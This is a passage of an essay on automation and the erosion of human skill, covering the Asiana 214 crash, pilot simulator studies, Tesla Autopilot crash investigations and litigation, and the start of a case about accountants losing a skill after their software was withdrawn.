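On 6 July 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul with 307 people on board, struck the seawall in front of runway 28L at San Francisco on a clear morning. Three passengers died and 49 people suffered serious injuries. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the engines were at idle during the final descent, and the autothrottle was no longer controlling the speed. The autothrottle moves the thrust levers to keep an aircraft at the speed its pilots have chosen. Roger Cox, who investigated the crash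 for the NTSB, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the autothrottle worked exactly as its designers intended.

*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the pilot at the controls was a captain with 9,684 flying hours, most recently on the Airbus A320. He was training to fly the 777 and had 33.5 hours of airline flying in it. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours in the 777, but this was his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer sat behind them as an observer.

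### How the autothrottle stopped holding the speed

The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the pilots had to manage the descent themselves. Controllers told them to hold 180 knots until they were five miles out, and they reached that point about 400 feet too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected a mode called flight level change.

This mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the pilots have entered on the control panel. Less than a minute earlier, the trainee had entered 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so it started to climb. Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214* reprints the NTSB's almost second-by-second account of what followed.

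| Time | What happened | State of the autothrottle |
|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26 | Trainee selects flight level change | Goes from "speed" to "thrust" and adds power for a climb |
| 11:26:29 | Trainee disconnects the autopilot | Still in "thrust" |
| 11:26:33 | Trainee pulls the thrust levers back to idle | Goes to "hold" and stops moving the levers |
| 11:26:43 | Instructor switches off the trainee's flight director | Still in "hold" |
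| 11:27:15 | Aircraft passes 500 feet at 137 knots, its target speed | Still in "hold", engines idling |
| 11:27:43 | Instructor pushes the levers forward at about 110 knots | Goes to "thrust" a second or two later |
| 11:27:50 | Aircraft hits the seawall | |

In hold mode the autothrottle cuts the power to its own motors, and the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Cox explains that Boeing meant this as a convenience, because pilots of older models had to switch the autothrottle off to change the power temporarily. Hold mode is also a normal part of a descent in flight level change. The autopilot then controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the autothrottle does not need to. Flight 214 had been in hold mode five minutes earlier without trouble. The second time, the trainee had disconnected the autopilot, so only he could control the speed, but he thought the autothrottle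 was doing it. This was a mode error, since he flew as if the autothrottle were in "speed" when it was in "hold".

The pilots would have undone the mistake by accident if they had turned off both of their flight directors, which draw bars on the display to show a pilot where to point the nose. When the autopilot and both flight directors are off, the autothrottle returns to speed mode. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off on visual approaches and then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on. The instructor believed he had done so, but the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from its hearing on the crash, notes that the two were never off at the same time.

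### What the pilots believed and what they could see

The trainee told investigators that the autothrottle was "always working". He thought it would take over again as soon as he let go of the levers, and would add power by itself if the aircraft became dangerously slow, as he was used to on the A320. The 777 has such a feature, which pilots call wake-up. It should have come on at about 124 knots on this approach, but it does not work in hold mode. Informa Markets points out the paradox that the autothrottle will wake up when it is fully disconnected but not when it is connected and in hold.

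Many other pilots misunderstood the system too. When investigators asked four of Asiana's instructors to predict what the autothrottle would do after the trainee's inputs, two answered correctly, one was wrong and one did not know. FlightGlobal reports that a test pilot from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had not understood the same feature on the Boeing 787. An Asiana ground instructor had run into it three times in flight and warned his classes about it, including the trainee's. But *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) quotes Cox as saying that the airline neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it. Asiana's simulator sessions probably made the misunderstanding worse, because they demonstrated the wake-up feature without the exception, so pilots saw the protection work and had no reason to doubt it.

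The label at the top of each pilot's main screen correctly changed from "THR" to "HOLD". A green box surrounded the new label for ten seconds, and the label stayed after the box disappeared, but none of the three pilots noticed the change. The airline's procedures required the trainee to call out his choice of mode, but he had not, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. Lacagnina adds that, according to research the NTSB cited, pilots often miss mode changes on this part of the display, especially unexpected ones. Reading the label might not have been enough, because a pilot also had to remember that, with the autopilot off, "HOLD" meant no automated system was controlling the speed.

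The screen also showed the airspeed falling. The instructor pushed the levers forward 28 seconds after it dropped below 137 knots. William Bramble, the NTSB's human performance investigator, said in a conference talk reported by Rosenkrans that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the trainee at least 24. They were busy with the descent, and people who are busy with manual tasks pay less attention to what they think a machine is handling. The aircraft had a low-speed warning, but its designers had intended it for cruising flight, far above the ground. It sounded 11 seconds before impact. The NTSB's tests suggest that full power at that moment would just have saved the aircraft, but the pilots acted about four seconds later.

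### Blame for the crew, Boeing and Asiana

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists four failures by the crew: they mismanaged the descent, the trainee unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, they did not monitor the airspeed adequately, and they abandoned the landing too late. It also lists five contributing factors:

1. the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately, making mode error more likely;
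2. the crew's nonstandard communication about these systems;
3. the trainee's inadequate training in visual approaches;
4. the instructor's inadequate supervision;
5. fatigue, as it was about half past three in the morning in Seoul.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to watch the speed, but argued that the aircraft should have maintained it. KQED reports that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about this problem. NTSB member Christopher Hart said the crew had over-relied on systems they did not fully understand, while fellow member Robert Sumwalt said he did not think the crew's competence was the issue, because the pilot had expected the aircraft to do something it was not designed to do.

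Sumwalt's explanation fits the last minute of the flight well, but the descent had already gone wrong by then, for reasons unrelated to the autothrottle. As a rule of thumb, an aircraft on the normal path loses about 300 feet per nautical mile, so at 6.3 miles it should have been at roughly 1,900 feet. The crew were at 2,600 feet and slowed their descent at that point. The trainee had never flown a visual approach in the 777 without the radio beam, except in a simulator. Bramble said that the mental part of this skill can fade when pilots rely on precise guidance. But nobody had tested the trainee's skill years earlier, so the investigation cannot show whether he had lost it or had never properly learned it.

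Asiana told its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB recommended that the airline change this policy to allow more manual flight, in training and on ordinary flights. In its full report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the Board argued that with more practice the trainee would most likely have noticed the falling speed, added power and made better use of trim. Trimming an aircraft sets its controls so that it keeps a given speed without pressure on the control column. If it then slows down, the pilot notices because he has to start pulling. The trainee had not trimmed after disconnecting the autopilot, so he was already pulling with a force of 15 to 20 pounds, and a few more pounds were easy to miss. Bramble thought the trainee might have brought this habit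 from the A320, which he had not needed to trim by hand.

More manual flying would not have taught the pilot how hold mode works. The NTSB treated that gap in his knowledge as a separate problem and called for a simpler design and better training on the system.

### Sixteen pilots without their computers

One crash is weak evidence about pilots in general. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took away their automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, 623 of them in the previous year, and had spent nearly three quarters of their careers in aircraft with a flight management computer, which works out the route and follows it. Each flew for about five hours around Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. A 747 pilot sat beside them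 and carried out routine tasks on request, but had instructions not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

The first part of the study tested hand-eye skills, such as reading the instruments and moving the controls. The pilots flew with full automation, then by hand with the flight director and autothrottle, then by hand with neither autopilot nor flight director. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all of these aids off, but they still flew well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with full automation, compared with 23% and 15% in the two manual conditions, though these differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the hurried phase after an abandoned landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one manual condition and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots' skills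 as rusty but largely intact.

For the second part, the researchers removed the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned this in their early training but no longer practised it.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
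| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The others still knew how to work the equipment, since nearly all of them tuned the beacon and flew to it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Bainbridge expected operators to lose fine manual control first, but these pilots had kept it better than the thinking that goes with it.

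The researchers then secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults and made instruments fail. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong. Yet 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The five pilots who never looked at the other altimeters, which were working, were all among the 12. The remaining seven had noticed a problem and checked another altimeter, but still followed the faulty one.

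Pilots did worse when a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong. All but one slowed down until the control column shook to warn of a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. Half set off this warning four or more times, one of them 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The test was harsher than a normal flight, in which the warning system would usually work and a colleague would speak up. But the pilots of Flight 214 crashed even with two colleagues watching the same instruments.

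### Wandering minds and lost skill

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task, the flight more generally, or something else. With the flight computer on, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = .56), and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. Mind-wandering was even more strongly correlated with the number of stall warnings (r = .76).

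Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them if they think about other things. The theory is reasonable, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. With only 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval around .56 runs from about .09 to .83, so the true relationship could be anything from negligible to very strong. The researchers also measured thoughts and errors on the same day, so a pilot who had slept badly or found the experiment dull might have daydreamed and made mistakes without having lost any skill over the years. Less able pilots may also be more likely to daydream. Most importantly, nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, and the study had no comparison group of equally experienced pilots who had flown without it. The study therefore shows that the pilots' mental skills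 were poor, but not that automation was the cause.

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their mental skills deteriorated significantly. Disuse therefore seems to cause this pattern, and Casner's pilots were not using their old navigation skills. This leaves untested whether supervising a computer, which pilots do for hundreds of hours a year, protects those skills any better than not flying at all.

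The FAA has since paid for a study of which mental skills fade when pilots stop flying. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of eight pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. One group was flying regularly, one had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and one had been away for one to two years. Knowledge of the automation appeared to be the most vulnerable, including how the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director interact and what the mode labels mean. The crew of Flight 214 lacked this knowledge. Pilots' ability to collect information, put it together and make estimates also seemed to fade more than their ability to plan or communicate.

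The study cannot answer the question that Casner and colleagues left open, because its groups differed in how long they had been away from flying, not in how much automation they had used. But half of all the pilots, including some who flew regularly, had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits. Lubold and colleagues also found that what pilots thought they had done sometimes differed from what they had done. This matters for any policy that lets pilots decide when they need practice.

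Other recent evidence on hand-flying is less encouraging. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that a working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, found many pilots too reliant on automation and deficient in basic hand-flying. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes flight data from one large airline outside Europe, where 25 to 30% of pilots began to use the rudder heavily after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. These findings do not necessarily contradict those of Casner and colleagues, whose pilots had learned to fly by hand thoroughly before they used much automation. Casner and colleagues warned that their results might no longer hold if airlines cut back that early training. A newer pilot who never learned the skill as well would be a case of never-skilling, which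 an experiment on veterans could not detect.

### Accident rates have fallen

Airline accidents have become rarer as automation has spread, the opposite of what we should see if it were making pilots dangerously unskilled. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* quotes Willie Walsh, the head of the airline association IATA, as saying that there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025, a fall of more than a third in the rate. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal, with 394 deaths on board. The rate for all accidents was 1.32 per million flights, better than 1.42 in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. With so few accidents, one or two more can change a year's figures, so the longer periods are a better guide.

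Airbus' *Accident Rates* compares generations of aircraft. The fourth generation, which began with the A320 in 1988, has computers that stop pilots from flying beyond safe limits. Its rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight is 91% lower than the third generation's, and it had no such accidents in the past decade. Airbus sells these aircraft, but the figures cover more than 293 million flights, and it would be hard to argue that this protection has done more harm than good.

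These numbers are strong evidence that flying with modern systems is safer, but much weaker evidence of what pilots can do without them. Better engines, weather forecasts, warning systems and training have also contributed to the fall. Unlike an autopilot, the protection Airbus describes takes away little practice, because the pilot keeps flying and it steps in near the aircraft's limits.

Accident rates can also fall while pilots get worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that automation leaves a crew with a serious problem once in 10,000 flights, and that crews mishandle one such problem in 100. The result is one accident per million flights. If better systems make these problems ten times rarer, but pilots with less practice mishandle three in 100, the rate falls to 0.3 accidents per million flights. Passengers are then much safer, so the decline in skill might be acceptable, especially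 if regular practice could lower the rate further.

Critics of automation also use a misleading statistic. ICAO's *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a 2019 paper by the United States, Canada, Peru and Trinidad and Tobago, reports that errors in manual flying contributed to 92% of accidents involving flight-path management from 2009 to 2016. The figure counts only flights that ended in an accident, and pilots often take over by hand when a flight is already in trouble. It does not show how often pilots fly by hand without incident, or whether they used to do it better.

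### Where pilots should practise

Regulators broadly agree that pilots need more practice, but disagree about how much they should get with passengers on board. The FAA requires airline pilots to fly a set of manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, including recovery from a full stall, and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings, the failure that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble. Its 2022 guidance also suggests extensive manual flying on normal flights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) acknowledges that automation has greatly improved safety and that using it continuously does not maintain manual skills. It encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights, after considering the weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience. None of this is mandatory,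 and EASA found that policies in Europe range from full automation except during take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible.

EASA's caution is understandable, since practising manual flying on a busy approach adds some risk. But Sunjoo Advani, a training consultant who in 2025 presented a survey of just over 20 airlines, argued that simulators are too forgiving and cannot fully reproduce real traffic, fatigue and surprise. In the survey, 30% of the airlines admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand. Some respondents said that pilots avoid manual flying because they fear that the airline's data monitoring will flag their deviations, and that the least experienced pilots practise least. The survey collected the views of training managers and chief pilots and did not test any pilots, so it is better evidence about airlines' policies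 than about pilots' skill.

Most of this advice concerns manual handling, which Casner's pilots had retained best. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot for the last few thousand feet while still following the flight director gets some practice at moving the controls, but little at working out where the aircraft is or which instrument is wrong. Casner and colleagues recommended practicing these mental skills separately and more often, and suggested that ordinary computer-based simulators, which put no passengers at risk, might be good enough.

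## Tesla Autopilot and drivers with no special training

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators and usually have a few minutes to sort out a problem in the air. Drivers may have one or two seconds, and few train again after passing their test. Norman's *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a talk to a symposium on automated vehicles, draws this comparison and warns that carmakers were repeating old mistakes. Tesla's Autopilot fits his description of the danger because it needs constant supervision and Tesla sold it to ordinary drivers.

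Autopilot combined two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control kept to a speed the driver had set and slowed behind other vehicles. Autosteer used a camera and other sensors to find the lane markings and steer between them. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes this combination as Level 2, or partial automation. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road, understand the system's limits and be ready to take over at any moment. Norman objected to this intermediate level of automation in 1989.

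According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the owner's manual for the Tesla Model X contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. Before using Autosteer, drivers also had to accept a notice that it did not make the car autonomous and that it was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. But Autosteer would engage on any road where the software could detect lane markings.

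### How the car judged attention

Autosteer checked for torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. In early 2018, a driver following another vehicle on a divided highway at more than 45 mph could go three minutes without applying any torque before a message appeared. A chime followed 15 seconds later and a second one 10 seconds after that. If the driver ignored these warnings for another 5 seconds, the car turned on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop. A car at 65 mph would travel nearly four miles in the three and a half minutes before it began to slow. Using the turn signal or pressing a button on the wheel restarted the count.

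Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. A light grip might not register, while a driver with one hand on the wheel and both eyes on a phone could pass as attentive. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes in which the car had detected the driver's hands, but the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and four never gave one.

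In 2021 Tesla also began to monitor drivers with a cabin camera in cars that had one. A camera can detect that a driver is looking down at a phone, but not that a driver looking at the road is thinking about something else. The NTSB cites research by Strayer and colleagues (2013), who found that even hands-free phones significantly impair driving.

### Six seconds in Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X he had received four months earlier. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. An exit lane split off to the left ahead of him, and the paved triangle between the lanes ended in a concrete barrier. The NTSB reconstructed the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's records.

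| Time before impact | Distance to the barrier's crash cushion | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | More than 560 feet | Followed another car at 64 to 66 mph, with its cruise speed set to 75 |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Steered left towards the triangle, detecting no force on the wheel |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | Lost sight of the car ahead and began to accelerate from 61.9 mph |
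| 0 seconds | 0 feet | Hit the cushion at 70.8 mph |

The driver neither braked nor steered, and he died in hospital that afternoon. The cushion should have absorbed much of the impact, but a crash 11 days earlier had crushed it and the state had not yet replaced it. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

Autopilot gave no warning as it left the lane. Tesla's engineers thought it had probably lost track of the lane briefly, or had followed the left line because it was clearer than the worn one on the right. The automatic brakes did not react either, because Tesla, like most carmakers, had designed them mainly to recognise vehicles. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tested such brakes only against vehicles and at no more than 45 mph. Someone watching the road would have seen the lane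 lines, two traffic cones and a fallen barricade.

The driver was probably playing a strategy game on his phone. The game was open and the phone was using data at a rate typical of online play, although the records can't show whether he was holding the phone. He had played on his way to work every day that week.

He also knew about the fault. On 27 February and 19 March, Autosteer had turned left at what appears to have been the same place. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected it within two seconds. After the second incident he texted a friend that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". He watched videos about Autopilot in his spare time and belonged to an owners' group. He could operate the system, drive without it, and identify the junction where it failed. But four days after the second incident he was apparently playing a game at that junction,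 and his knowledge could help him only if he was paying attention.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed Autopilot's steering first, then the driver's failure to respond, which the agency attributed to distraction and over-reliance. It also said the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if the driver was not paying attention, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. That is very likely true, but it doesn't excuse the car's weak check on driver attention, because Autopilot depends on the driver paying attention.

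### Would a faster alert have helped?

In the last minute before the crash, the car detected no force on the wheel 43% of the time. It gave no alert, and had given none for 15 minutes. European rules required a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and Tesla told the NTSB that its cars in Europe complied. The technology therefore allowed a much shorter interval than the one Tesla chose for the United States.

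A 15-second warning might have discouraged the driver from playing games at all, but it would have come too late for his final lapse. A 2015 NHTSA study cited by the NTSB found that alerts after 2 seconds of inattention kept drivers more attentive than alerts after 7 seconds. When the car unexpectedly changed lanes, an alert that combined two signals, such as a sound and a light, was better than a single signal at getting drivers to take back control. If a timer had started when the Model X turned left, the 2-second alert would have come almost four seconds before the impact, and the 7-second alert after it.

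That study compared alerts with one another, so it does not show how much attention drivers lose when they turn the automation on. The NTSB cites research by Banks and colleagues (2018) in which drivers often stopped paying attention during automated driving, sometimes for long periods. But any fair judgement of Autopilot has to compare its users with people who drive by hand, who are not always attentive either. In a naturalistic study of more than 3,000 drivers, Dingus and colleagues (2016) found that drivers were 3.6 times as likely to crash while using a handheld phone as while driving undistracted. A 2018 survey estimated that 9.7% of American drivers were using some kind of phone at a typical moment in daylight.

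Tesla shortened its alert times after the crash. In June 2018 it also added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the car detects unusual lane lines. This alert is close to the feedback Norman wanted, because it warns the driver that the car is having trouble. The NTSB could not say whether the new alert would have prevented the crash.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

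In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autosteer. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes about half of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 13 were fatal, killing 14 people.

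| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Car hit something ahead that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| Car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer without meaning to, and the car left the road | 111 |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the collisions with something ahead. In 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten in 19 of those. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could determine how the driver responded, the driver had satisfied Tesla's attention checks but braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

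The crashes in which drivers switched off Autosteer look like mode errors. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer stopped but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the system. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, whereas other makers' systems paused and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

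These figures include only crashes, so they leave out cases where a driver noticed a mistake and corrected it in time, as the Mountain View driver did twice. NHTSA also could not establish how often cars on Autopilot crash, because Tesla mostly received data only on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report. NHTSA based its criticism on how the crashes happened. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a weak attention check with a system that let drivers use it freely.

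### The recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, including every model with Autopilot. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" but did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, a simpler way to turn Autosteer on and off, extra checks outside controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that nearly 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

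NHTSA soon doubted that the update was enough and opened a new inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), after 20 more crashes and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. Twenty crashes among two million cars in about four months prove little, since nobody knows how many there would have been without the update. A stronger objection is that part of the remedy relied on the cooperation of the drivers it should have restrained, because owners had to opt in to that part and could easily reverse it.

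### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami had to divide the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in April 2019 George McGee drove a Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

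The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Michigan Public, 2025). Tesla says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total from $243 million to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit is a multiple of the full $129 million.

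The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in August. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing that deserves punishment, and points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) objects to a legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The driver's share of the blame bears more on the size of the punishment than on Tesla's liability, since a driver can be mostly to blame for a crash that a better design would have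 made less likely.

### What the name suggests

NHTSA objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the system too much. Other carmakers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". In Tesla's defence, an aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision, so the name is accurate for anyone who knows how pilots use one, though most car buyers probably don't know this. However, NHTSA did not measure whether the name changed how anyone drove, and the Mountain View driver knew that his car could make mistakes.

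In December 2025 a California judge ruled that Tesla's marketing of Autopilot was deceptive. Tesla later avoided a halt to its sales in the state. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cite the ruling in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) and make the same criticism of the name of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla now adds "Supervised" to that name because the driver still has to watch the road.

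### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's other defence is that its systems prevent crashes. The senators' letter quotes Tesla's chief financial officer as saying a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and describes a chart Elon Musk used to claim 85% fewer crashes. In a Reuters investigation carried by Carrier Management (2026), 11 traffic-safety researchers reviewed Tesla's method, and ten of them called the result misleading marketing.

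The senators list several problems with the comparison:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
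- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

Landes writes in *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* that the first problem alone makes FSD look about three times better than it should. Correcting it would reduce a claim of "seven times safer" to a little over two times.

Comparisons of crash rates with and without Autopilot can also mislead because drivers use it on different roads from those they drive without it. Tesla intended it for controlled-access highways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars have one crash per million miles on highways and four per million on city streets, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, the crash rate with it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.3 per million miles. If only 30% of other miles are on highways, the rate without it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4, or 3.1. Autopilot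 then appears to cut the crash rate by more than half, although it has no effect. People who buy new Teslas may also differ from other motorists in age, income and caution, and may switch the system off when driving gets difficult. A fair test would compare the same people in the same cars on the same kinds of road, with the system on and off.

Even a fair test would measure the car and its driver together. When the Mountain View driver corrected Autosteer on 19 March, he probably prevented a crash, and the drive became another safe trip with Autopilot. Tesla's systems may well make driving safer overall, but these figures can't show how much of that safety is due to the software and how much to the people supervising it.

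Regulators have not settled the matter either. Landes reports that the Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026 without publishing an independent analysis of crash rates. In March, according to Electrek, NHTSA had three open inquiries into FSD, covering its performance in poor visibility, 58 incidents of traffic violations such as running red lights, and Tesla's crash reporting.

### Taking the driver out

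Norman called himself a fan of completely automated cars and objected only to the stage before full automation. For that stage, he proposed that drivers make the larger decisions, such as where to turn and how fast to go, while the car handles the precise steering and braking, so that drivers stay involved all the time. Young and Stanton's advice is stricter, since they would leave the driver in active control until the car can do everything.

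A driverless car has no driver who could become complacent while supervising it, but also nobody who might catch its mistakes. In the earlier formula for errors, d falls to zero and every software error reaches the road, so the software has to be good enough by itself. It also has to detect when it is in difficulty, which is Norman's other problem, because nobody on board can do so for it. Stopping is not always a safe response. The senators' letter cites a news report from April 2026 that five cars from Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had blocked emergency crews during a shooting.

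*NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition that accused Tesla's Robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. In November, the agency opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school-bus violations, most of which happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*. These cases do not show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Showing that would require comparing their crash rates on similar roads.

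Norman also expected people's driving skills to fade as cars took over more of the work. The investigations of Autopilot examined what drivers did with the system on and did not measure how well its regular users drive without it. Someone who only rides in driverless taxis may not need that skill, but anyone who also drives a rented car on holiday still does.

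## Accountants who lost their automated software

In 2015 managers at a Finnish accounting firm withdrew a program that had handled a difficult part of the accountants' work, and discovered by accident that the accountants could no longer do that part themselves.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case of a firm it calls AccComp, which had nearly 1,000 employees and did the accounts of other companies. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to the case with more interviews and a theory. The firm's software applied rules based on national tax law, and its maker updated the rules when the law changed. It was not AI in today's sense. The earlier paper says that AccComp used the software for over a decade, but the later, fuller paper says seven years,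 from 2008 to 2015.

### What the program did

The program dealt with fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. A company spreads the cost of these assets over several years, which accountants call depreciation, and in Finland it may do so differently in its accounts and in its tax return. For example, if a machine costs 100,000 euros, the company might write off 10,000 in its accounts in the first year but 25,000 for tax. Someone then has to record the 15,000 euro difference and track it for years. The law gives little practical guidance on this, so accountants learn it mainly by doing it.

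An accountant entered the purchase price and the method of depreciation into the program, which calculated the rest and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's own form. The program also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. Errors, which had been frequent, almost disappeared.

AccComp's managers replaced the program because they wanted a single system for all accounting. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to handle them in Excel. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences, which the old program had done automatically. Consultants from the old program's maker had to trace the error and produce correct reports.

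### What the accountants no longer knew

Some of the lost knowledge was about how to do the task. Sue (a pseudonym) had worked at the firm for 15 years and had long experience with fixed assets, but was now unsure how to do the task. Her colleague Amy had never done the work without the program, so she had never developed the skill, a problem known as never-skilling that Bainbridge expected in later generations.

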